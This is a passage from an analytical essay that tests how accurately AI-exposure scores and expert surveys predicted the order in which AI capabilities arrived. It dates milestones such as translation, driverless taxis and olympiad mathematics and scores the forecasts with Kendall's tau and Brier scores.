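Matching by meaning still produces false matches. Operators of computer-controlled machine tools have the task of changing the machine's program and entering new specifications. The closest patent to this task was about recording changes to network equipment in a blockchain ledger. Another patent, on planning radiotherapy, matched the work of radiation therapists but also that of substance abuse counsellors, who draw up treatment plans for their clients. Software that learns from past radiotherapy plans can't plan counselling, though Septiandri and colleagues present this match as a strength because one patent can apply to several sectors.

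Two of the researchers judged whether the patent was relevant to the task in 100 randomly chosen pairs. They agreed closely, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.84. This shows that they judged relevance consistently, but it doesn't measure how many matches were right.

Some patents match a task's subject but not its activity. For MRI technologists, the best match is a patent on detecting when a patient moves during a scan. The invention improves the scanner, but someone still has to interview patients and position them on the table. Electro-mechanical technicians rank sixth, and their best match links the task of training robots with AI software to a patent on training robots. They score high on that task because they work *with* the technology in the patent.

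Patent-overlap scores are less useful as forecasts because text overlap is good at finding work that involves AI, even though AI may be far from able to do that work itself.

### What patents record, and when

Patent scores still have advantages over ratings. Filing a patent costs money, so a patent is stronger evidence of where technology is going than a crowd worker's survey answer. Matching patents to tasks also requires no raters. Researchers do choose which patents to include and where to set the cut-off, but others can see and change those choices.

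Because patents are dated, Septiandri and colleagues could also count newly matched tasks by year. They found that healthcare came first, as patents on medical imaging and diagnosis appeared. It had eight new tasks in 2016 and only one by 2019. Software development and earth drilling rose from no new tasks in 2016 to six in 2019. These counts give an order by year, which the rubrics in use at the time could not provide.

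However, the years are when the patent office granted the patents. The office usually takes a couple of years to grant an application, and a firm may take several more to build the product or never build it. Some firms patent an idea only to block competitors or protect themselves in court. A patent granted in 2016 may therefore describe a capability that already existed or one that was still many years away.

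Adding new patents to keep the scores current can make a task stop counting as impacted even though AI has lost no ability. With patents from 2010 to 2020, software developers ranked eighth and computer programmers twelfth, whereas Frey and Osborne gave application developers a low probability of automation. When the researchers added patents from 2021 and 2022, nine of the top 20 occupations dropped out of the list, including both of these. The cut-off probably explains much of this. Adding patents can't reduce a task's similarity to its closest patent, but it can raise the 90th percentile, which is the cut-off for counting as impacted. Capabilities that have arrived don't disappear in this way, and a fixed cut-off would avoid the problem.

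A more serious problem is that some kinds of AI result in few patents that name a task. Firms can keep an invention secret, or publish it as a research paper or open code. General-purpose models are even harder to capture. A patent on training a neural network to predict the next word in a text would yield the pair "predict, word", which describes almost nobody's job. Yet a model trained this way might proofread, translate and draft letters, and those tasks would score low because the patent doesn't mention them. Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that their patents do not capture large language models, which may be why proofreaders scored near the bottom.

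Steele and Cruz point out that plug-ins and wrappers, which add features or an interface to an existing language model, are often difficult to patent, while robots and scientific instruments are more suitable. This bias is consistent with Webb's high scores for physical and scientific jobs and with the many operators of medical scanners in the later study's ranking. Work that depends on dealing with people may also score low partly because inventors file fewer patents on it.

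The choice of patent office matters even for physical work. Dredge operators rank second from the bottom on US patents alone, but their exposure rises when the researchers add patents from China, Japan and South Korea, as does that of bakers and solar panel installers. But the scores with and without the foreign patents have an overall correlation of 0.93, so adding countries changes the ranking much less than switching to a different kind of exposure score.

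Researchers can also use text matching to compare tasks with records of AI use instead of patents. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* compares each task with 680 O\*NET tasks for which people had used Anthropic's model Claude, and scores it by its similarity to the closest one. These scores have a correlation of 0.28 with exposure ratings from language models. Records of use avoid the problem with general-purpose models because they show what people do with a model, regardless of what its patents describe. But a task scores high only if people already use AI for something similar, so the measure is better at detecting capabilities that arrived recently than at predicting those that are far off.

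## Dating what arrived between 2015 and 2025

Ratings and patents can both be used to predict an order, but neither shows when AI became able to do a task. To test a predicted order, a researcher has to date the arrivals separately. The researcher first writes down a standard for each task that specifies how good the result must be, under what conditions, and with how much human help. The researcher then looks for the first system that met the standard and notes any dispute about whether it did, so that someone who disagrees can change the date and repeat the test.

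Most dates found this way are the latest that a capability could have arrived. A company may have had a working system for months before announcing it, and existing systems may be able to do some tasks that nobody has tried them on.

### Four kinds of standard

The most common standard is benchmark parity, which a system reaches when it matches people on a fixed test. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system matched professional translators on a set of Chinese news stories translated into English. Their raters judged one sentence at a time. Later that year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators whole articles instead, and the translators preferred the human versions. Anyone who needs a document to read well as a whole would therefore date translation later than 2018.

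A second standard is a win over people in a contest, which is easy to date because contests have rules and a result. In August 2022, Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. But Allen had generated hundreds of images and edited the one he entered, so his win shows that a person with an image generator could beat the other entrants, not that the generator could do an illustrator's job.

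A working product has to handle whatever requests its users make. In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Those are the company's own figures, and by 2025 Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again.

The last of the four standards is that a paying customer accepts the work. It gives the earliest date, even though it sounds demanding. In July 2014, the Associated Press began publishing company earnings reports that software had written from financial data. The software filled in templates, which worked for earnings reports but not for most other stories. A task's arrival date depends at least as much on how narrowly someone defines the task as on which standard they use.

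### One task, five dates

Driving shows how far a date can move. All the dates below come from Waymo or from the Google project that became Waymo.

| Standard | First met |
|---|---|
| A passenger rides alone on public streets with nobody at the wheel | October 2015 |
| The public can pay for rides, with an employee ready to take over | December 2018 |
| The public can book rides with no employee in the car, in part of the Phoenix area | October 2020 |
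| The company may charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco | August 2023 |
| The car can go anywhere a human taxi driver would | Not by the end of 2025 |

Under the first standard, AI could drive a taxi before it could translate a news story, but under the last, it could write programs and win mathematics medals before it could drive a taxi. A score that ranked driving early and one that ranked it late could therefore each count as correct, depending on the standard.

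The fourth date also differs from the others because it marks when a Californian regulator gave permission, and the cars may have been good enough earlier. A researcher who mixes permission dates with demonstration dates will date regulated work too late compared with unregulated work.

### Nine tasks and their first dates

Alexander judged in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that AI could write simple Python programs by 2021, and the table below uses that date. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold.

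| Task | First date | Standard | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| News writing | July 2014 | A news agency publishes routine earnings reports written by software | Associated Press |
| Translation | March 2018 | Parity with professionals on single sentences of Chinese news (disputed) | Microsoft |
| Taxi driving | October 2020 | The public can book driverless rides in part of one urban area | Waymo |
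| Programming | 2021 | Writes a simple algorithm from a specification | Alexander |
| Illustration | August 2022 | A picture made with AI wins an art prize, with a person choosing and editing | Colorado State Fair |
| Customer chat support | February 2024 | Handles most of one company's chats, with customers as satisfied as with staff | Klarna |
| Competition mathematics | July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
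| Restaurant cooking | Not by the end of 2025 | Cooks an ordinary restaurant's full and changing menu without help | – |
| House cleaning | Not by the end of 2025 | Cleans an unfamiliar home without help | – |

The last two tasks were both partly within reach. Machines can already cook short, fixed menus in kitchens designed for them, though the Beijing noodle restaurant of 2026 still did not meet the cooking standard. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a household robot, but planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it hadn't learned. The main change in 2026 was in mathematics, where two Chinese companies announced perfect olympiad scores in July.

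The order of neighbouring rows in this table means little, because the standards differ in difficulty. Programming would drop several places if the standard were maintaining a large piece of commercial software. Cooking and cleaning would still come last under most reasonable changes to the standards. A more basic weakness is that it was easy to choose these tasks and standards after seeing what AI could do.

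### A list fixed in advance

The best protection against hindsight is a list of tasks that someone else wrote beforehand. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts and elsewhere asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, ranging from folding laundry to proving theorems. Each task came with a written standard, which is given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). For example, a robot must fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

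Each researcher received four of the tasks at random. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each version of each question therefore got only about 20 answers.

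The median answers gave poker at the level of a World Series winner even odds of arriving within three years of the survey, and the video game Angry Birds within four. The medians were much longer for a best-selling novel (30 years), a win in the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates (35 years), and publishable theorems (50 years). Fifteen of the 32 milestones shared a median of ten years, so the medians do not rank those fifteen against one another.

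### How the 2016 forecasts scored

Levermore (2023) checked the list in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had arrived, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities implied that about nine would have arrived by then.

He then calculated a Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

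Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast for an event that happens adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, to the sum before averaging, while a 10% forecast adds 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29), so their overall sense of pace was good. Levermore also randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest.

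That evidence is weaker than it looks. Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once, and the average score over all possible shuffles of the probabilities he used is about 0.27. A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who expected nine arrivals but had no idea which ones, and so gave every milestone a 28% chance. That forecaster would score 0.22. By this measure, the experts' knowledge of individual tasks barely improved their score. Levermore's method penalises them somewhat, because he rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he counted it as 10%.

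The raw counts show a little more forecasting skill. Four of the eight milestones that the experts gave at least a 50% chance had arrived, compared with six of the other 24.

Alexander compared predicted and actual years instead. He wrote that the experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late, with no consistent bias. His own dates seem to show six milestones early and eight late relative to the median forecast, if overdue milestones count as late, but this hardly changes the conclusion. Angry Birds was the only milestone outside the experts' 90% range, because they had thought it almost certain to be feasible by then.

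### Milestones that are hard to settle

A few debatable judgements can change these results. Levermore's score was initially 0.19, but rose to 0.21 after he changed his mind about two milestones, StarCraft and explaining a computer's moves in a game. A commenter on his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, calculated that one more arrival would raise it to 0.24. These changes are larger than the experts' lead over the forecaster who gives everything 28%.

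The Atari milestone shows why honest judges disagree. It required an AI to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, using no knowledge specific to any game. In 2020, Google DeepMind announced that its Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard benchmark. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, worked through the wording:

- **The opponents:** they did seem to be professional testers, but had only about two hours to practise each game.
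- **The games:** the Atari 2600 console has hundreds, not 57. However, researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a larger list, so success on these probably meant that the rest were within reach.
- **The knowledge:** as far as Grace could tell, the system used nothing specific to one game.

Six years before the experts' median date, Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. Levermore and Alexander both marked it as unmet three years later.

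There was a similar argument about speech transcription. The survey's standard was a typical human transcribing varied accents in a noisy environment. One commenter on Levermore's post wanted AI to match the best human transcribers, while another found OpenAI's Whisper better than most people in quiet conditions but apparently worse in noise. Shortening a standard can also change it. Alexander's table has robots folding laundry "as well as the best humans", which is much harder than the original standard of matching the median shop employee.

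A milestone is "feasible" if a lab could achieve it, but a judge can only see what labs have done. Angry Birds was still unmet in 2023, and Metaculus' *AI agents vs Portal 2* (2024) still lists a forecast for Angry Birds rather than a result. A reply under Levermore's post suggests that no major lab had seriously tried. Levermore guessed that if top labs had attempted Angry Birds, laundry and two other unmet game milestones a year earlier, there was a 40–50% chance that they would have achieved two of them. The recorded order therefore partly reflects what labs cared about, which makes any score that predicts only technical difficulty look less accurate.

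### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers and kept all 32 milestones, including those that AI had already met. This time, Alexander found nine arrivals earlier than the median forecast and none later. In eight of the nine cases, the researchers had given such an early arrival less than a 10% chance.

Some of these forecasts gave future dates for things AI had already done. The median respondent expected AI to beat top poker professionals in 2027, but the program Pluribus had done so in 2019. The median forecast for writing simple Python programs was 2025, though Alexander dates that ability to 2021. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. That would not explain their forecasts for five milestones that they put between four and ten years away. According to Alexander's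 judges, ChatGPT met all five about three months after the survey closed.

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a delay that sounds right, such as a few years for easy tasks and about ten for moderately hard ones. If so, the predicted dates should move later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, halfway between no change, as expected if people held to a fixed date, and six years, as expected if they held to a fixed delay. If Alexander is right, the 2016 experts did well partly because AI happened to progress at about the pace their habitual delays implied.

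The third survey, in October 2023, reached 2,778 researchers from six publication venues instead of two. ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, yet the forecasts for the 32 milestones moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the first survey in 2016, 15 now had later dates. They again kept the milestones that AI had already met. They also added seven tasks, including building a payment website, wiring a house, and finding and patching a security flaw.

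Later forecasts of programming benchmarks have been both too low and too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. On a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real software bugs, some forecasters expected scores of about 90% by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the actual result nearer 80%.

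### Was the order better than the dates?

Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks experts in 2022 expected AI to achieve first and the ones it did achieve.

Alexander's arrival dates and the published medians from the 2016 survey allow a rough calculation of Kendall's tau. By June 2023, 11 milestones had arrival dates and 21 didn't. Excluding pairs in which both milestones were unmet or both arrived in the same year leaves 268 pairs. Ranking the milestones by the experts' median year gets 135 pairs right and 66 wrong, with 67 tied, for a tau of (135 − 66)/268, or 0.26. The researchers who gave probabilities did better, with a tau of 0.37. Ranking the milestones by the chance they gave of arrival within ten years gets 167 pairs right and 67 wrong, with 34 tied.

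If the milestones had arrived independently, a random order would reach a tau of 0.26 about one time in twelve and 0.37 about one time in forty. ChatGPT alone accounted for several arrivals, so the evidence is weaker than those odds suggest. Still, the experts did better than the rule that screen-based work comes before manual work. Only three of the 32 milestones need a robot body, so the rule leaves most pairs tied and its tau is 0.12.

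These results also depend on how we date disputed and later arrivals. The table shows the results if Grace was right about Atari, or if the Putnam milestone arrived in 2025. The second assumption seems reasonable given the olympiad gold medals that year and the survey's generous definition of "feasible".

| Arrivals counted | Tau, ranked by median year | Tau, ranked by ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|
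| Alexander's dates only | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Alexander's dates, plus Atari in 2020 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Alexander's dates, plus the Putnam in 2025 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The last row probably understates the experts' accuracy, because it adds one milestone the experts ranked late but still counts others as unmet that have probably arrived since 2023, such as translating as well as a bilingual person. A full update would need a date for each of them. For now, a task score meant to predict the order should beat a tau of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on this list, which is low but was achieved by experts who knew the technology well.

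Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Seven milestones involve winning or learning to play a game, and their median forecast was typically five years. Another six involve answering questions, writing an essay, explaining game moves or writing simple code, and their forecast was typically ten years. By June 2023, Alexander counted all six of these as met, but poker was the only game milestone he counted. In 2016, AI's most famous successes were in games, and the experts may have assumed that this would continue.

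Forecasts for mathematics were even further off. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house in 17 years, prove publishable theorems in 22, and solve a famous open problem in 27. They expected it to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before either mathematical milestone. Even in 2025, experts disagreed widely about when AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems (six then still open) that each carry a million-dollar reward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of one panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

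In mid-2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* described AI proving dozens of obscure theorems. Its author had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and at first thought the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous. The survey's theorem milestone requires AI to choose its own theorems and prove them routinely, so judges could still disagree about whether AI has met it. But the surveyed researchers had expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems, five years longer than to wire a house, and it was proving obscure ones by the dozen within three years of the survey.

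## Comparing the predicted order with the actual order

Most of the nine dated tasks have an obvious counterpart among the occupations that Frey and Osborne scored. Programming could match either computer programmers or software developers, which they list separately. The table uses computer programmers because the standard for the task was writing a simple algorithm from a specification, which is closer to a programmer's work.

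Each row compares a task with the tasks that arrived after it. The predicted order is right for a pair if the later task has the lower probability of computerisation.

| Task, in order of arrival | Occupation | Probability | Pairs right | Pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News writing | Reporters and correspondents | 0.11 | 2 | 6 |
| Translation | Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 2 | 5 |
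| Taxi driving | Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Programming | Computer programmers | 0.48 | 2 | 3 |
| Illustration | Fine artists, including illustrators | 0.042 | 0 | 4 |
| Customer chat support | Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Competition mathematics | Mathematicians | 0.047 | 0 | 2 |
| Restaurant cooking (not arrived) | Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | – | – |
| House cleaning (not arrived) | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | – | – |

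News writing arrived before everything else, so reporters should have the highest probability. Only illustrators and mathematicians score below their 0.11, which makes two pairs right and six wrong. Nobody yet knows whether cooking or cleaning will come first, so 35 of the 36 pairs count:

tau = (12 − 23)/35 = −0.31

The predicted order did worse than a random order would on average, although a random order would do at least this badly about one time in seven. With only nine tasks, chosen with hindsight, the comparison can only illustrate the problem. Cooking or cleaning is involved in 13 of the 23 wrong pairs. Among the seven tasks that had arrived, Frey and Osborne's probabilities ordered 11 pairs correctly and 10 incorrectly, about what chance would produce.

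The result depends considerably on the date used for taxi driving. Tau rises to −0.26 if driving arrived in October 2015, when a passenger first rode with nobody at the wheel. It falls to −0.43 if the date is August 2023, when Waymo got permission to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. It falls further, to −0.58, if driving counts as having arrived only once a car can go anywhere a taxi driver would.

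The choice of occupation can affect tau even more. Cooking a restaurant's full and changing menu is arguably a chef's job, and chefs and head cooks have a probability of only 0.10. Using that number raises tau from −0.31 to −0.03. Replacing programmers with application developers improves two pairs and worsens two, so tau stays at −0.31.

For house cleaning, the Oxford workshop was more accurate than the statistical model built on its labels. The raters labelled maids and housekeeping cleaners as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 0.69 probability of automation. Six of the 70 labelled occupations received a probability on the opposite side of 0.5 from their label, including waiters, who were labelled not automatable but received 0.94. If cleaning were moved to the end of the predicted order, as its label implies, tau would be 0.03.

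### Three obstacles, each of them half gone

Frey and Osborne expected engineers to make progress on perception and dexterity first, and on creative and social intelligence last. The actual order was in large part the reverse, and engineers overcame one part of each obstacle but not another.

- **Perception and manipulation:** cars could perceive their surroundings well enough by October 2020 to carry the public around part of Phoenix without a driver. Robots still couldn't handle the objects in an unfamiliar home at the end of 2025.
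- **Creative intelligence:** image generators and language models could produce prize-winning pictures and competent essays by 2022 and 2023. Whether they can produce radically new art is harder to say.
- **Social intelligence:** software was handling most of one company's customer chats by early 2024. Persuading or comforting someone in the same room remained a human job.

In 2013 Frey and Osborne nearly identified why creativity might stop being an obstacle to automation. Their 2023 reappraisal recalls that they had noted a computer could in principle make subtle jokes if it had a large database of human jokes and a way to benchmark its own. Language models now have both. But none of the nine O\*NET ratings behind the scores measured whether such a database existed for a given kind of work, so the scores did not take this into account.

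They also claim some successes, such as fashion models, who had a probability of 0.98 and began to face competition from digital models a few years later. A list of 702 occupations will inevitably include some hits, so a test has to count every pair. The list could still prove more accurate as a forecast of whole occupations. In slides for a talk, Osborne presented the probabilities as predictions of automatability by 2030. If restaurant cooks are fully automatable by then, their probability of 0.96 will look accurate, but cooking will still have arrived after writing and programming.

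### The revised forecast of 2023

In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne replaced the old obstacles with narrower ones. On social intelligence, they now thought that AI could potentially do any task that people can do remotely, but that trust and persuasion in person would stay hard. They expected firms to use AI for simple transactions and keep people for long-standing relationships. This has held up fairly well. Klarna's assistant did mostly transactional work, and the company later went back to recruiting people. This is a weak test, though, because language models have no bodies and few developers have tried to build a machine that can hold an audience's attention in person.

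Their claim about driving was less accurate. They expected automation of perception tasks to stay in structured, low-stakes settings such as warehouses because an accident, unlike a bad paragraph, can't be undone. But the public could already book driverless rides in Phoenix, and from August 2023 people could pay for them in San Francisco, a setting that is neither structured nor low-stakes. Fear of accidents did slow deployment, so the argument better explains when people adopt a capability than when it arrives.

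On creativity, they argued that AI recombines existing ideas and would be better at sequels than at new narratives. It might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. They had some evidence, including a crowdsourcing experiment in which AI's solutions had potentially high financial value but were generally less novel than people's. Their more fundamental reason was that AI does best when people know what to optimise for, like the score in a video game, and nobody can define a score for something entirely new.

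A mathematical proof can be original and still be possible to check, so a developer can reward a system for finding one without knowing in advance what it will look like. Frey and Osborne did not allow for this because they treated originality and the difficulty of checking as a single obstacle. AI reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 and was proving dozens of theorems a year later. Frey and Osborne's claim may still be right about fiction and art, where critics don't agree on what counts as a breakthrough.

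The olympiad result also counts against their view that language models would compete with average talent rather than stars. They reasoned that the models learn from huge amounts of mostly average writing, because experts don't produce enough text. Gold medals go to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, and all the contestants are already among the strongest young mathematicians in their countries.

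Their most consequential claim was that the upper bound for language models might not be far above the models of 2023. Training text was running short, many experts expected chip progress to slow by about 2025, and GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million to train. They concluded that scaling up existing models was unlikely to widen the scope of automation much.

Companies went on to spend far more. In September 2024 OpenAI also released a model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its competitors soon did the same. Frey and Osborne had made an exception for major breakthroughs, and they could fairly count this as one. But a forecaster reading the paper in 2023 would have expected progress in programming and mathematics to stall, and could not have known which improvements would count as exceptions.

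### Which machine-learning criteria still held in 2025

Some of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria have held up better than others. The criteria described what made a task easy for AI systems to learn in 2017, when engineers trained most systems for a single task.

| A task is suitable for machine learning if it... | Still a good guide in 2025? |
|---|---|
| has well-defined inputs and outputs | Partly. Exact specifications helped, but chatbots also coped with vague requests |
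| has many digital examples | Partly. Robots still lacked data, but a language model could do tasks it had seen few examples of |
| gives clear feedback on success | Yes. Programming and competition mathematics both advanced quickly |
| tolerates some error | Yes for deciding where to use AI, less so for predicting what it could do |
| doesn't change quickly | Partly. A user could put new facts in the request |
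| needs no long chains of reasoning | No |
| needs no detailed explanation | Mostly no. Models explained their answers readily, though not always accurately |
| needs no special dexterity | Yes |

The criterion about reasoning failed most clearly. Olympiad contestants get four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days, and must write full proofs. Fixing faults in real software requires background knowledge as well as many steps, and by the end of 2025 the best models could fix about 80% of the faults in one benchmark. The software result matters because the original criterion could be read as covering only chains of reasoning that rely on common sense, which olympiad problems hardly need.

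The criterion was reasonable when Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote it, but it soon became outdated. Frey and Osborne cite a test of college physics problems on which GPT-3.5 scored at the 39th percentile of human performance and GPT-4, months later, scored at the 96th. They add that models may have memorised answers to common exam questions, so the real improvement was perhaps smaller.

Competition mathematics has exact problems and clear feedback, which raise its score, but it also takes long reasoning, which lowers the score. A ranking based on the average of all the statements can't show that feedback would matter more than reasoning.

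The total suitability scores did poorly on language work. Epoch AI compared the older measures with four kinds of work where case studies had found AI useful by 2023: customer support, translation, software engineering and management consulting. The suitability scores generally rated these as less exposed. Public address announcers were among the five least suitable occupations, although synthetic voices read scripts aloud well. The rubric's separate criteria have been more useful than the total score, because forecasters can drop any that stop working.

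### Why language work ranked high before ChatGPT

Felten, Raj and Seamans did much better on the same comparison, with high scores for all four kinds of work. Their method dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Several of their ten AI applications involve language, and many professional jobs rely heavily on reading and writing. None of the ten was robotics, so manual abilities were only weakly linked to the applications and manual jobs scored low. As a result, genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries ranked near the top, and dancers, fitness trainers and builders' helpers near the bottom. After ChatGPT's release, the researchers kept the structure of the measure but calculated separate versions for language modelling and image generation (Seamans, 2024).

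The four kinds of work are a biased test, because researchers do case studies where people have begun to use a technology. The comparison can show that a measure was right to give language work high scores, but not whether it was wrong to give other work high scores. A measure that rated every office job as highly exposed would also have passed.

Felten's scores also do little to predict the order within office work. They reflect how much a job relies on the relevant abilities, so they tend to be higher for more intellectually demanding work. Actuaries rank near the top, and mathematicians probably rank high too. But of the six screen-based tasks in the table above, competition mathematics arrived last.

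### What patents saw in a wastewater plant

Webb's scores correctly showed exposure to AI peaking in high-wage jobs, at around the 90th percentile of wages, which many people had wrong in 2019. Exposure to robots was highest in low-wage jobs, and exposure to ordinary software was highest in middle-wage jobs. *What jobs are affected by AI* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019) used the scores to argue that radiologists, legal professionals and optometrists would not be exempt from AI's effects. Computer programmers and management analysts also scored high. Food preparation workers scored near the bottom, which fits the late arrival of cooking as an AI capability.

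Other parts of the ranking can be explained only by what inventors were patenting. "Control" is one of the eight most frequent verbs in the titles of AI patents, with objects such as processes, emissions, turbines and plants. Plant operators control equipment, so their tasks match these patents, which probably explains why wastewater treatment operators rank first. Their work also suits the AI of that period, because sensors record it and efficiency is easy to measure. But a patent on adjusting a process with a neural network covers only part of the job, which also includes physical work such as clearing blocked pipes.

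According to Brookings' *Interactive*, agriculture had the highest median score of 22 occupational groups because many AI patents concern geospatial technology and soil testing. Webb's scores are also high for astronomers, but he says AI looks more like a tool for astronomers than a replacement.

Webb checked his method against an earlier study of lawyers by Dana Remus and Frank Levy and found that it classified 95% of their tasks the same way, weighted by the time they take. Because that study was also a forecast, the agreement doesn't show that his method predicted events correctly. In some places, his written account of what makes a task learnable held up better than his ranking. He named translation and interpreting medical images as easy to learn, and put tidying a room among the tasks where success is hard to measure. But he also thought that dexterous manipulation would suit reinforcement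 learning better than public relations would, because engineers can simulate a robot more easily than a person. By 2025, AI could draft a passable press release but still couldn't clean a house. Language models had learned from text people wrote, so engineers didn't need to simulate a person.

### How many of the scores can be right

The most closely related pair in Epoch AI's comparison, the suitability scores and an early version of Felten's, shared 8% of their variance. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) made a wider comparison of scores from a decade of research, including some for robots and ordinary software, and found that a typical pair shared about 7% of its variance. Some pairs were negatively correlated. For example, occupations with high exposure to software on Webb's measure tended to score low on an older measure of computer use.

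Autor and his co-authors, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, treat the suitability, Felten and Webb scores as complementary, since each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do. That is reasonable for a study of hiring, but all three can't also be accurate forecasts of one order. If two scores are uncorrelated with each other, and their correlations with the actual order are a and b, then

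a² + b² ≤ 1

If two scores are uncorrelated and one has a correlation of 0.8 with the actual order, the other can reach 0.6 at most. Three uncorrelated scores could all reach only 0.58. A little agreement raises the limit considerably. Two scores with a correlation of 0.28, like Epoch AI's closest pair, could both reach 0.8. Low agreement therefore rules out several scores being very good, but it doesn't show that all of them are bad.

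Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found a correlation of 0.86 between two newer scores, Felten's and Eloundou's, across 773 occupations. Webb's scores had almost no correlation with either (0.03 and −0.03). Schaal's figure of 0.31 for Webb and Felten is higher, perhaps because the versions or occupations compared were different, but it still means that the two scores share only about 10% of their variance.

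### The computer-or-not rule

Rai thinks the Felten and Eloundou scores agree because both mostly measure how cognitive a job is. He compared the scores with indices of each occupation's cognitive and manual content, and with routine task intensity, an older measure of how much of a job is routine.

| Correlation with | Felten | Eloundou | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
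| Manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 | not given |
| Routine task intensity | −0.33 | −0.30 | not given |

Manual content alone accounts for about 83% of the variation in Felten's scores (0.91²) and 69% of the variation in Eloundou's. Rai also found that the applications behind Felten's scores hardly differ from one another, since a single factor explains about 88% of their variation. Crowd workers who rated image recognition and translation separately must have given them similar patterns of links. Jobs with higher scores on either measure pay better, but after Rai controls for cognitive content, higher scores go with lower pay. Webb's scores don't have this problem, though Rai points out that nobody has established what they measure.

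His criticism matters most for studies of wages and employment, where a researcher may attribute to AI something that has always been true of cognitive jobs. It matters less for predicting the order in which capabilities arrive. If AI does reach cognitive work first, a score that mostly measures cognitive content will predict well, although a forecaster could do about as well by asking only whether the work is cognitive.

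The simplest version of that forecast asks whether people do the task on a computer. Applied to the nine tasks, it puts driving, cooking and cleaning after the other six. This gets 14 pairs right and four wrong and leaves 17 tied:

tau = (14 − 4)/35 = 0.29

All four errors involve driving, so the result ranges from 0.23 to 0.55 depending on which of the earlier dates for driving is used. The result could be luck, since nine of the 84 ways to pick three tasks as the late ones would do at least as well. The rule also did worse on the 32 survey milestones, where its tau was 0.12. Still, it did much better on the nine tasks than Frey and Osborne's list, whose tau was negative and about the same size as the rule's.

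The large negative correlation with manual content suggests that Felten's scores would also put the six screen-based tasks ahead of the three manual ones. If so, they would get ten more pairs right than wrong, as the rule does, and their tau would fall between −0.20 and 0.77, depending on how they ordered the 17 pairs that the rule leaves tied. There is little reason to expect them to get many more than half of those 17 pairs right, because their ten applications behave almost like one and they include no measure of difficulty.

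Frey and Osborne arrived at nearly the same rule in 2023, when they wrote that AI could automate a task if people could do it remotely. The rule is a sensible starting point, but forecasters can't use it to predict the order within office work, such as whether translation will come before mathematics.

Agreement between scores is also weaker evidence when the scores overlap. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) treats its labour-market findings as stronger because they are consistent across five measures of exposure. If several of those measures mostly capture cognitive content, they are closer to one measure counted several times.

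### What the errors have in common

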